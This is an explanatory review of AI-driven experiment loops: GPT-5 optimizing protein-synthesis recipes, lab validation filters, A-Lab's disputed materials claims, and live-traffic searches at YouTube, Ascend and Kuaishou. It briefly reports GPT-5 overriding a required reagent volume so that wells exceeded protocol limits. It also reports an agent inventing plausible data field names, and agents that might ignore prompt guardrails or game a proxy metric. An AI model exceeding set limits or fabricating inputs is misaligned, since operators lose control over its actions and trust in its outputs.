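The main score was the cost of a recipe's ingredients divided by the amount of protein it made. The software converted brightness into grams using wells on the same plate that contained purified protein at 15 known concentrations, with three wells per concentration. Every plate also had positive controls, which should produce protein, and negative controls, which should not.

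| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 began without example recipes or earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Redesigned DNA, better lysate, web access, data-analysis tools and the paper that held the previous record |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change in method |
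| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of choosing among GPT-5's designs |

The recipes in the table add up to 28,008, but Smith and colleagues report 29,527 for the same 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes, totals that may include plates outside the six rounds.

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Its yield was 3.04 grams per litre, 27% more than the earlier 2.39. However, the team took the record's figures from a 2025 paper by Olsen and colleagues and did not run that recipe in its own laboratory, so differences in lysate or equipment could account for part of the gap.

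At the published prices, a litre of the old mixture cost $1,676 and a litre of the new one about $1,283. Roughly five-sixths of that difference came from using less lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. The standard protocol put a fixed amount of each into every well, so GPT-5 probably did not choose those amounts. It contributed by finding mixtures that still gave a high yield with less lysate and DNA.

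The cause of the large improvement in round 3 is also unclear. Ginkgo's staff had just changed the DNA and the lysate, while GPT-5 had gained new tools and read the paper by Olsen and colleagues. These changes happened at the same time, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

People loaded the machines, wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the lysate and stock solutions, bought the ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and tested the finalists by hand. In its early notebook entries, GPT-5 criticized the large differences between wells with the same recipe. Staff fixed much of the problem by changing the solutions, for example by diluting some so that the robots could dispense them more accurately.

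A recipe tuned on one protein may not work for others. When the team tried one of its best recipes on 12 other proteins, six had yields high enough to see on a standard laboratory gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Ginkgo Bioworks now sells an improved mix from the project.

### Filters before the experiment

Ginkgo's laboratory used rules written in Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, to keep unsuitable designs off its machines. The rules covered the plate layout, controls, number of replicates, available ingredients and permitted volumes. GPT-5 could fill in recipes but could not write instructions for the robots. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the check.

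Two bad plates still got through. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a basic solution to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received more liquid than the protocol allowed. The team added a rule against this. In the other, an error converting nanolitres to microlitres left only glucose and ribose in each recipe, so the reactions made no protein. Each volume was probably allowed on its own, so only a rule about the chemistry would have caught the error.

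The team also tried to predict which valid designs were worth running. In rounds 0 to 2, another language model acted as a senior scientist and graded them. Rounds 3 and 4 used no grades, and round 5 graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that human experts had written. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low grades, and costs fell in the rounds without grading. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the grading in rounds 0 to 2 helped. Checking whether a robot can carry out a design is much easier than predicting whether the design will work.

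*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's VERID, which adds a simulation of the laboratory's current state. The simulation tracks the liquid in each well, the supply of pipette tips and the position of equipment, and every set of commands must first pass a simulated run. In one test, the simulator rejected an agent's attempt to lower eight tips into a trough at once because the tips needed 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long.

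The same tests, which used only dyes and water, also show what this filter can miss. Each step in a series of dilutions should have halved the concentration, but most dyes were diluted by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing after it saw the measurements, and a person found on video that the tips were working at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing more thoroughly brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

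Protein designers rely on a more ambitious filter, software that predicts whether a design will fold and bind to its target. Delley and colleagues report that 60% to more than 80% of the top-ranked designs typically fail in the laboratory. Such a filter can still save a lot of money. If filtering costs c per candidate, a share p of candidates passes, an experiment costs C and a share q of the tested candidates works, the cost of each success is

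$$\frac{c/p + C}{q}$$

For example, if filtering costs 10 cents per candidate and 1% of candidates pass, the laboratory spends $10 on filtering for each candidate it tests. If each experiment costs $100 and 30% of tested candidates work, each success costs about $367. Without the filter, if only 1% of candidates would work, each success would cost $10,000. But the laboratory never tests the candidates that the filter rejects, so it can't learn which of them would have worked.

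Filters can also prevent accidents. VERID checks for collisions and incompatible chemicals before the robots move. For some biological work, the choice of task matters more than filtering, because a protocol that looks harmless could make dangerous research easier. For this reason, OpenAI limited another laboratory project, with the company Red Queen Bio, to a benign system.

### Batches, plate effects and replicates

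FunSearch could score a program within seconds and use it as a parent soon afterwards, whereas GPT-5 designed all 7,809 recipes of its last round before seeing a result from any of them. Running many plates at once doesn't give the search more opportunities to learn from its results. Large batches also need variety, because near-identical recipes waste wells. *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis* (Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues, 2025) therefore selected batches that were both informative and diverse.

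Every test also uses materials. Olsen and colleagues reported a cost of $1,676 per litre, so the four wells for one recipe contain about 13 cents' worth of ingredients, not counting plates and machine time. FunSearch's programs cost less than a tenth of a cent each.

Recipes on different plates may also have been tested under different conditions. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates incubated for up to 30 hours instead of 20, and others had six hours with shaking. Lysate also varies between batches. The purified protein on each plate corrects for differences in the brightness reading, but it can't reveal a weak lysate because it is added ready-made. A positive control can, because a weak lysate lowers its yield too. From round 3, GPT-5 received the control results, incubation times and reagent lot numbers, so it could take these differences into account.

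Replicates on the same plate share its conditions. If plate conditions add an error of σ_p and individual wells an error of σ_w, then the average over m plates, with r wells on each, has an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mr}}$$

After staff improved the solutions, the typical variation between replicate wells was 17%. If the plate error was 10%, four wells on one plate would give an error of 13%, while one well on each of four plates would give 10%. Even 100 wells on one plate would not bring the error below 10%. Plate error matters less when both recipes are on the same plate, because it affects them similarly.

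Averaging four wells reduces a 17% error to 8.5%, if plate effects are ignored. The winner's curse is still considerable at that error, since the apparent winner would have looked about 32% better than average even if all 7,809 recipes in the last round had been equally good. But the real differences between recipes were much larger than the error. For example, recipes with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it.

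Smith and colleagues retested the leading recipes in larger wells and, by hand, in 2-millilitre tubes, which let in more oxygen and so generally raise the yield. The record-setting recipe made 0.29 grams per litre in the small wells used for the search and 3.04 in tubes. Another finalist made 0.78 in the small wells but 2.77 in tubes. The search had therefore optimized small-well yield as a proxy for tube yield, and among the finalists this proxy poorly predicted which recipe would come first in tubes.

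The best number of replicates depends on the noise and on how hard good candidates are to find. Ginkgo's rules required four, so GPT-5 did not have to choose the number. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave this choice to five language models in a simulated laboratory. Each model had 15 rounds of four measurements and could test new candidates or retest old ones. The measurements had a typical error of 7.3%.

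On an artificial problem, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements to retest candidates they had already measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% for retests and often chose a winner it had measured only once. All five models tested made worse final choices than a simple scripted rule that used 24% of its measurements for retests. On data from two real proteins, the best scripted rules retested almost no candidates, so 24% is not a general recommendation.

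Karim and Keon also tested what would happen if Gemini 3.1 Pro used its last round to retest its leading candidates. Retesting recovered only about a quarter of what the model had lost by choosing the wrong candidate from those it had measured. This suggests that promising candidates have to be retested throughout the search, not only at the end.

### A-Lab and its X-ray patterns

Fluorescence is a fairly direct measure of how much protein a well contains. The measurements at Berkeley's A-Lab, which used robots to make inorganic compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, were harder to interpret. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

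The robots mixed and heated powders, ground the product and put it in an X-ray instrument. Crystals scatter X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on the arrangement of their atoms, so each compound produces a pattern of peaks. Machine-learning models estimated which compounds were in the powder and in what proportions. Another program checked these estimates with Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. A recipe succeeded if the target made up more than half of the product. If the first recipes for a target failed, an algorithm used the results to propose others.

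The laboratory had no measured X-ray patterns for its targets, so it compared the powders' patterns with ones simulated from predicted structures. Its score therefore depended on the X-ray measurement, the predicted structure and the software that compared the patterns.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found problems with 35 of the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes, a count that includes two made with human help. Some had more than one problem:

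| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The model fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| There was no evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms | 24 |
| The identification was correct, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerned disorder. In a disordered crystal, different metals share the same positions at random instead of each having its own. The database of predicted materials contained only ordered structures. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

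Some X-ray patterns contained enough information to show the mistake. The predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ should have a peak near 21.1°, but the measured pattern had none there and matched a well-known mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. For a compound of lead, tin and antimony, X-rays could hardly distinguish the ordered form from the disordered one, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally and the two forms have nearly identical patterns. Better software would help with Mg₃NiO₄, but identifying the form of the second compound requires a different measurement.

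Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and did not consider their own fits definitive. In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had replied to an earlier version of the criticism with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a human could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (Chemistry World, 2024).

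In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) report that they reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explain that "new" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic" instead of "novel" materials.

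The corrected count is therefore 36 of 57. These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined. The corrected paper by Szymanski and colleagues also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues wanted evidence of a material that nobody had made before. The corrected results support A-Lab's ability to make most of its targets in this broader sense, but no longer support the claim of dozens of discoveries.

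Wrong identifications can also misdirect a search. A-Lab stopped looking for recipes once its analysis indicated that the target made up most of a sample, so a false success could end the search too early. It also recorded which pairs of substances reacted and used these records to skip recipes with predictable results, which could remove up to 80% of the possible experiments. A mistake in the records could rule out a good recipe without a test. In practice, 30 of the 36 confirmed targets came from recipes based on earlier literature, and the feedback loop added only six.

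### Evolutionary search in the laboratory

A laboratory search uses measured scores only if experimental results help choose the next candidates. The search for quantum circuits for Willow did not use them, because the circuits ran on the chip after the search had finished. A search in which a computer ranks protein designs before a single laboratory test doesn't use them either.

GPT-5's work with Ginkgo does meet this criterion, but its process was looser than FunSearch's because the model received data from earlier rounds and designed new plates without a fixed rule for choosing parent recipes. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes a similar process for DNA synthesis, in which language-model agents changed the ingredients after each set of results.

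Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist that uses language models to propose and test hypotheses about yeast. Its experiments are used to test explanations rather than to find the best recipe. *LabEvolver* (2026) changes an agent's behaviour between experiments, using the agent's experience to improve its laboratory skills and safety rules.

The project with Red Queen Bio came closer to an evolutionary search. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 proposed changes to a method for joining pieces of DNA and inserting them into bacteria. For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten protocols in each of five rounds. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies that grew, and gave GPT-5 the best results for the next round.

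Each of the 44 protocols was measured only once. When the scientists retested the top eight, many showed smaller gains. OpenAI describes a "jackpot" effect, in which one unusually good result could carry a whole family of protocols into later rounds. The best protocol confirmed by retesting came from the fifth round and improved the joining step 2.6-fold.

The announcement's headline figure, a 79-fold improvement, also includes the gain from changing how the bacteria take up DNA. GPT-5 proposed 13 protocols for that step in a single round, and the best one gave a 36-fold gain. Most of the total improvement therefore came from comparing these proposals rather than from the evolutionary search.

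## YouTube's recommender, searched offline and judged on live users

YouTube says its recommendation system aims to maximize long-term viewer satisfaction. No instrument can measure that, whereas Ginkgo's laboratory could measure the protein that GPT-5 was trying to increase.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google let language models redesign the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The system uses quick offline tests to pick out promising redesigns, then runs A/B tests of them on real viewers. The live scores go back into the search, unlike in the Borg work, where the scheduling rule ran on Google's live fleet only after the search had ended.

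### A search wrapped around a training run

The problem has two levels. At the lower level, an ordinary training run fits the ranking model to logs of what viewers did:

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D};\theta,\Phi)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D for the logs, and L for the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training labels. Φ is the configuration, which stays fixed during a training run. It includes the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights), the network architecture and the reward. The reward is the formula that turns a viewer's behaviour into a training label, for example by combining watch time, survey answers and return visits.

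The upper level searches for the best configuration:

$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\Phi) \le C$$

M stands for the north star metrics, Google's term for the metrics a product team wants to improve. G covers constraints such as the cost of training, and C is their limit. Each candidate is a configuration, but viewers encounter only the model trained from it.

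In this search, the language model may rewrite the reward, which is one of the system's own proxies, as long as the north star metrics improve. Most operators write the score themselves and don't let the search change it. Eureka could test its rewards quickly on simulated robots, but Wang and colleagues have no such test for viewers, whose reactions take days or weeks to appear.

### A fast loop, a slow loop and a shared journal

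The proposals come mainly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's language models. A candidate passes through these steps:

1. **Read.** An offline agent receives the current configuration, its objectives, its guardrails and an experiment journal. The journal lists earlier code changes with their offline and live results.
2. **Propose.** The agent forms a hypothesis and writes a code change. Separate prompts handle the optimizer, the architecture and the reward, so that irrelevant code doesn't confuse the model. Another prompt reviews the code for errors.
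3. **Filter.** The agent trains new optimizers and architectures, which usually takes hours, and ranks them by loss. New rewards get a different test.
4. **Check.** The best candidates join a queue that also accepts engineers' own proposals. Software confirms that each one compiles, has enough training data and hasn't drifted too far from the baseline.
5. **Test.** An online agent gives the trained model a slice of YouTube's traffic and compares it with the current version.
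6. **Record.** The online agent writes the north star metrics into the journal, where the offline agent will read them.

The first three steps form the fast loop, which can try hundreds of ideas before any viewer sees one. The remaining steps form the slow loop.

Live results affect the search only through the journal. If a model had a low loss but did badly with viewers, the offline agent can read about the failure there and avoid similar ideas. As with GPT-5 at Ginkgo, no fixed rule makes the best live candidate the parent of the next candidate.

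Wang and colleagues tested whether the journal helped on the optimizer task, with six runs of 70 ideas for each setting. The agent reached the lowest loss when it saw the full history, sorted by result. It did worse with only the best entry or the best five, with an unsorted history, or with no history. This test used offline loss, so it doesn't establish that reading past live results leads to better live results. The team also noticed that the agent proposed textbook improvements when the journal was empty and that, without a prompt to explore, it tended to try a learning rate of 0.11 after 0.1.

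### Why training loss can't compare two rewards

Two optimizers can be compared by loss because both models are predicting the same labels, but a new reward changes the labels. A model trained to predict clicks will usually have a lower loss than one trained to predict clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. In the extreme case, a reward that gave every video the same value would allow a loss of zero, but the resulting model would be no help in choosing which video to recommend.

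The agent therefore tests a proposed reward by querying the logs for signals that correlate with behaviour the team considers desirable, such as spending a long time on a video. The search can run many such queries in parallel without training a model.

Correlation is a weaker test than loss. The logs contain only videos that the existing ranker selected, and a signal may correlate with long viewing because heavy users produce more of both. To reduce the first problem, an earlier YouTube ranker occasionally moved a random video to the top of the list, and the team calculated correlations on those videos alone (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Learned Ranking Function*).

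The agent's successful reward combined three new signals: whether the viewer was actively engaging with the site, how attached the viewer was to the channel, and video quality. All three are plausible signs of satisfaction. But if the filter favours signals that predict engagement, it may reject one that reflects satisfaction without raising viewing time, and the A/B test will not correct that mistake.

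In another case, from a revised version of the paper for the 2026 RecSys conference, the system had no offline score. It tuned four reward settings in two weeks using only live results. This was a much smaller search than one over the reward's code, and it wasn't entirely new. Wu and colleagues had already tuned reward parameters in live experiments, training each experimental model on about 1% of traffic so that many could run side by side.

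### Gains of a few hundredths of a per cent

The paper's first version reports six changes. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 95% level.

| Change | YouTube-wide metric | Metric for the page itself |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer, RMSprop | +0.06%* | +0.12%* |
| Training four times as fast | −0.01% | +0.06% |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% | +0.09%* |
| Gates that let the network suppress noisy inputs | +0.06%* | +0.14%* |
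| Refinement of those gates | −0.02% | +0.12%* |
| New reward | +0.03%* | +0.13%* |

The revised version covers seven changes on the main surface. Four had significant YouTube-wide gains, of 0.05% to 0.06%.

These estimates are not precise to two decimal places. A statistically significant gain of 0.06% could have a 95% confidence interval running from just above 0 to just under 0.12%. The two training changes were meant to save computing, so a neutral result was a success, but the true effect could still be a loss as large as the gains elsewhere in the table.

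The watch page's own metric is easier to move than YouTube's overall metric and can be misleading. In a test by Wu and colleagues, a change to the ranking formula raised the page's contribution by 0.2% but lowered the overall metric by 0.46%. The changed formula no longer counted what viewers would have done elsewhere on YouTube if they had left the page. The refined gates may have had a mild version of this problem, since the page gained 0.12% with no measurable gain for YouTube as a whole.

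In the revised version, the agent's results outperformed 64% of engineers' past launches in one comparison and 73% in another. Some of the engineers' launches have done much better. Wu and colleagues' first ranker gained 0.21% (95% interval 0.04% to 0.38%), and a better model of how viewers click gained 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%). Those launches came earlier, however, when larger improvements were probably easier to find.

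The agent's clearest advantage is speed. It runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 under the human workflow, and Wang and colleagues say each one takes no engineering time. According to the revised version, model costs were about $20,000 over six months, which presumably covers the language models but not the computing needed to train hundreds of rankers. More experiments also produce more false alarms. If 100 useless changes all went to live tests, two or three would show a significant gain by luck.

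### Why a gain of 0.06% needs 44 million users per arm

An A/B test can detect a small effect only if it has enough users. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a common rule for the number needed in each arm, or group:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the metric between users, and δ is the change to detect. The 16 is 2(1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ.

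Suppose viewers watch for an average of 60 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. A gain of 0.06% is 0.036 minutes, or about two seconds. The formula gives 16 × 60² / 0.036², which is about 44 million users per arm, or 89 million for the whole test. Halving the effect quadruples the requirement:

| Change to detect | Users per arm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 160,000 |
| 0.66% | 367,000 |
| 0.21% | 3.6 million |
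| 0.06% | 44 million |
| 0.03% | 178 million |

The number of users YouTube actually needs could be higher or lower. It would be higher if the standard deviation of viewing time exceeds the mean, which is possible because viewing time differs greatly between people. But analysts can reduce the variance by adjusting for each user's earlier behaviour. If this removed half of the variance, 22 million users per arm would be enough.

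Few companies can run such tests. A service with a million users could put 500,000 in each arm and detect a gain of about 0.57%, nearly ten times the size of YouTube's. A shop with 100,000 customers could detect a gain of about 1.8%. Smaller operators can still use live scores to find large improvements, which may be more common in less optimized products, but they can't accumulate gains of a few hundredths of a per cent as YouTube does.

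Even YouTube has to limit how many users each experiment gets. Giving each of 100 candidates its own 44 million viewers, with one shared control group, would take about 4.5 billion people. Companies often put one user in several unrelated experiments at once, but a viewer can't get two versions of the same ranker on the same page. Most of the 100 weekly experiments therefore probably ran offline, or in live tests that could detect only larger effects. YouTube needs the offline filter even though it may reject good candidates.

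A more sensitive metric can also reduce the number of users a test needs. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, studied more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, with daily active users as the north star metric. They combined quicker signals into a proxy and tried it on over 500 later experiments. The proxy gave significant results 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. It detected 72% of the significant long-term effects on the north star, while the short-term north star detected about 40%. But across the 70 metrics they examined, the more sensitive ones tended to correlate less with the long-term north star.

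### Guardrails and the engineers' role

Some of the guardrails are instructions in the prompt, such as not to let a particular metric worsen by more than 1%. A language model can misjudge a change or overlook an instruction, so the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within this limit. The online agent provides a stronger safeguard by monitoring the metrics during each A/B test, and it can stop the test if any of them crosses its threshold.

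This protects viewers from badly broken models, but small harms can pass. A 1% limit is about 17 times the size of the gains the search is meant to find. The sample-size rule also applies to guardrails, so a test too small to detect a 0.06% gain will miss an equally small loss.

Engineers provide the initial research idea and review the final metrics. They can also steer the agent towards a topic, add constraints, submit their own candidates and reorder the queue. Before the search began, engineers also chose the north star metrics, the thresholds and the data that the agent could query. The paper's description, "end-to-end autonomous", applies to the work between the initial idea and the final human review.

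### Whether the metrics measure satisfaction

Wang and colleagues describe satisfaction as a hidden variable that can be observed only through delayed, noisy and sparse behaviour. They give watch time as an example north star metric. A gain in watch time is good evidence that people watched more, but weaker evidence that they were more satisfied.

YouTube has had to replace its proxies before. Its engineers learned in 2011 that people often clicked on a video without watching it, and added watch time to the recommendations in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20%. The company later decided that watch time was not enough either, because people sometimes regret what they watch. YouTube now also measures "valued watchtime", which counts only videos that viewers rate four or five stars in a survey.

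In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than two million survey responses from a Google recommendation platform. Viewers who had watched a similar share of a video often gave it very different ratings, so surveys add information that behaviour alone doesn't provide. But people answered only about 2% of the surveys, and only about one viewing in several thousand had a rating.

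Satisfied users are also more likely to answer surveys, as Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020). Suppose half of 100,000 surveyed viewers are satisfied, and that 3% of the satisfied and 1% of the others reply. The company receives 1,500 good ratings and 500 bad ones, so satisfaction appears to be 75%. Weighting each reply by the inverse of the viewer's probability of replying corrects the estimate to 50%, but the company has to estimate that probability with another model.

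Most viewings have no rating, so Google uses a model to predict the missing ratings. The live metric in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* combines these predictions with measured engagement and doesn't use survey answers directly. Wu and colleagues refer to that paper for the definition of their primary metric. A search that optimizes such a metric could therefore find videos that the prediction model overrates.

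A month-long A/B test provides some evidence against this worry. A recommender trained on predicted satisfaction increased the metric by 0.23%. Real five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, while one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89% and dislikes by 1.11%. The metric used a different model from the one that trained the recommender, which makes it harder to raise the score by exploiting one model's errors. But engineers designed the recommender's reward by hand, and an agent that tries hundreds of changes has many more chances to find a flaw in the metric.

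Live tests can also end before users' long-term behavior changes. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed two million people who rarely visited a large platform. After five months, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors. In a longer analysis, the change took a median of 14 weeks, far longer than a typical A/B test. The study also assumed that people visit more often because their experience has improved, though habit could also increase visits. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, which uses experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, describes accurately predicting long-term effects from short tests as an open problem.

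Zito and colleagues recommend a long-term holdback, a group of users who receive none of the changes launched based on a given proxy. This would suit the agent's launches, because if four gains of 0.06% are real and add up, the total of 0.24% takes only about 2.8 million users per arm to detect. Extra surveys in both groups could then test whether satisfaction had risen along with viewing, and the comparison would include any effect of the recommender on viewers' tastes.

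## Rankings and web pages evolved on live traffic

YouTube's search rejects most of its ideas offline, so viewers probably see only a few of them. Other systems rely more heavily on live users and use each live result directly to produce the next candidate. This approach predates today's language models. From 2016, Sentient Technologies sold Ascend, which evolved web pages by showing every candidate design to real visitors.

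### Ascend's web pages

Ascend's score was the conversion rate, the share of visitors who do what the site's owner wants, such as registering or buying something. Rates of 2% to 4% are typical. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes how a web designer first listed the elements of a page that could change and the options for each. Each candidate design combined one option per element. One example page had 13 elements with two to four options each, which allowed about 1.1 million possible designs.

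The search began with copies of the current page, each with one element changed. To make a new design, it took each element from either of two successful designs, and sometimes changed an element at random. It could find options that worked well together, but couldn't try a button colour that the designer hadn't listed.

In each generation, every new and surviving design received about 2,000 visits, and Ascend then kept the better half. At a conversion rate of 5.6%, 2,000 visits produce only about 112 conversions, with a standard error of about 9%. If 37 designs were all equally good, the luckiest would look about 20% better than the average. The team accepted this noise because a design only has to be promising to become a parent, and good designs received more visits in later generations.

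*Ascend by Evolv* (Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues, 2020), a later account, adds a correction for luck. The system scored each design by the probability that its true conversion rate exceeded the current page's, rather than by its raw conversion rate. The calculation started from the conversion rates of the design's parents, so a few lucky early visits had less influence.

The main case study comes from a website that connected people with online education programmes. Its designers had already tuned the search box by hand, and it converted 5.61% of visitors. They listed nine elements to vary, which gave 381,024 possible designs. Over 60 days in 2016, Ascend tested 111 of them in 599,008 visits. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) reports that the site's designers had nicknamed Ascend "the ugly widget generator". The best design used a bright background and a more direct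 call to action, and its estimated conversion rate was 8.22%, about 46.6% higher than the original's.

The team then ran a separate A/B test of the top three designs with about 6,500 new visits. The best one gained 43.5%, close to the original estimate. If the three designs and the control shared these visits equally, the 95% interval runs from roughly 10% to 85%. The retest is good evidence of a real improvement, but the interval is too wide to show much about how much the search had overestimated it.

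To reduce the winner's curse, *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2018) adds a final phase. This phase collects the best designs from all generations, then repeatedly gives them equal numbers of new visits and drops the worst until one remains. The visits for it come from taking about 10% of each earlier generation's traffic. In simulations, this method picked better winners, even with slightly less total traffic.

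Miikkulainen and colleagues also list 11 customers whose conversion rates rose by 9% to 434%, with a median of 38%. These are the company's own examples, and the list doesn't show which gains held up in a separate retest. But the gains are hundreds of times larger than YouTube's, which is why a site with ordinary traffic could run such a search.

### Kuaishou's A/B Agent

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, also sells goods through its app. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe a system that uses a language model to write strategies for recommending these goods. A strategy is a change to how the app finds or ranks items, together with its numerical settings. The system works in a loop:

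1. **Retrieve.** It searches a library of past experiments for strategies that might suit the new request. The library groups them by business area, place in the app, stage of the recommendation process and objective, and it includes failures.
2. **Write.** The language model combines this evidence into a new strategy.
3. **Judge.** Five language-model judges grade correctness, supporting evidence, completeness, feasibility and novelty. A separate overall grade decides which feasible strategy goes live.
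4. **Approve.** Human experts can block a strategy that threatens the system, but they don't edit it or judge its likely benefit.
5. **Test.** The strategy runs on 10% of production traffic, against a control group of the same size.
6. **Revise.** The system compares the result with the previous version and with similar experiments. It adjusts the settings of a promising strategy and replaces one that has stopped improving.

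To compare versions, the system reduces each test to one number, its utility:

$$U(v) = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} w_j\,\rho_j\,\Delta y_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k \in \text{guard}} w_k \max\left(0,\,-\rho_k\,\Delta y_k\right)$$

Here Δy is the measured change in a metric, w is the metric's importance, and ρ is a confidence weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks uncertain results. The first sum adds up the changes in the core metrics. The second is a penalty for guardrail metrics that fell, with no bonus for those that rose, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

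The first strategy in the live trial raised sales value by 1.123%, but three guardrail metrics fell, by 0.067%, 1.245% and 0.355%. The paper doesn't give the real weights, but if sales value were the only core metric and every weight were 1, the utility would be 1.123 − 1.667 = −0.544.

The confidence weight rightly discounts lucky gains, but it also discounts harm that a short test can't measure well. Halving the confidence in the 1.245% fall would raise the first strategy's utility to about +0.08. The formula also sets no fixed limit on how far a guardrail metric can fall, because a large enough core gain can outweigh the fall.

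The live trial took five rounds over eight days. Its core metric was gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold:

| Strategy | Time | Change in sales value | Confidence interval | Change in live-stream sales, a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, round 1 | 1 day | +1.123% | −3.38% to 5.62% | −1.245% |
| Agent, round 2 | 1 day | +2.566% | 0.20% to 4.93% | −1.136% |
| Agent, round 3 | 2 days | +2.902% | 0.38% to 5.43% | −0.108% |
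| Agent, round 4 | 2 days | +3.253% | 1.41% to 5.10% | +0.294% |
| Agent, round 5 | 2 days | +4.829% | 2.38% to 7.27% | +0.812% |
| Human experts, final | 14 days, 10 rounds | +2.679% | −0.22% to 5.58% | −0.636% |

The agent's final strategy gained 2.15 percentage points more than the experts'. But the two intervals overlap widely, and if they are 95% intervals from independent tests, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to +5.9 points. The agent may well have done better, but this trial doesn't establish it. The steady rise over five rounds is more encouraging, since the results of five equally good strategies with similar errors would come out in ascending order only about once in 120 tries.

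Jiang and colleagues describe the agent as 1.75 times as fast as the experts. It finished sooner because it stopped after half as many rounds, although each round took longer, at 1.6 days against 1.4 for the experts.

In the last round, sales value rose by 4.829%, but the number of orders rose by only 1.053%. If both figures cover the same sales, the average order value rose by about 3.7%. A few expensive purchases can change that average a lot in two days. Unlike Ascend's team, Jiang and colleagues report no separate retest of the winner.

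Google's Discover feed uses a similar loop for a narrower task. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to tune numerical settings, such as how much each of a ranking model's predictions counts towards an item's final score. One agent proposes settings, and another removes those that break the rules or resemble past failures. The rest go to A/B tests without an offline score. The next prompt includes the best settings so far and lessons from the live results. Google has launched several of the resulting configurations.

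### AgentX writes the production code too

Kuaishou's *AgentX* (2026) covers more of an engineer's work. One agent proposes ideas, another writes the production code, and a third runs and interprets the A/B test. The coding agent must look up data field names before using them, because it had previously invented plausible names that would have compiled but read meaningless data. Every new feature stays off until an experiment turns it on.

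People still control several steps:

| Step | What AgentX does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Proposes ideas and checks them against past experiments | Approve, revise, defer or reject the shortlist |
| Code | Writes and tests the change, then submits it for merging | Review the change |
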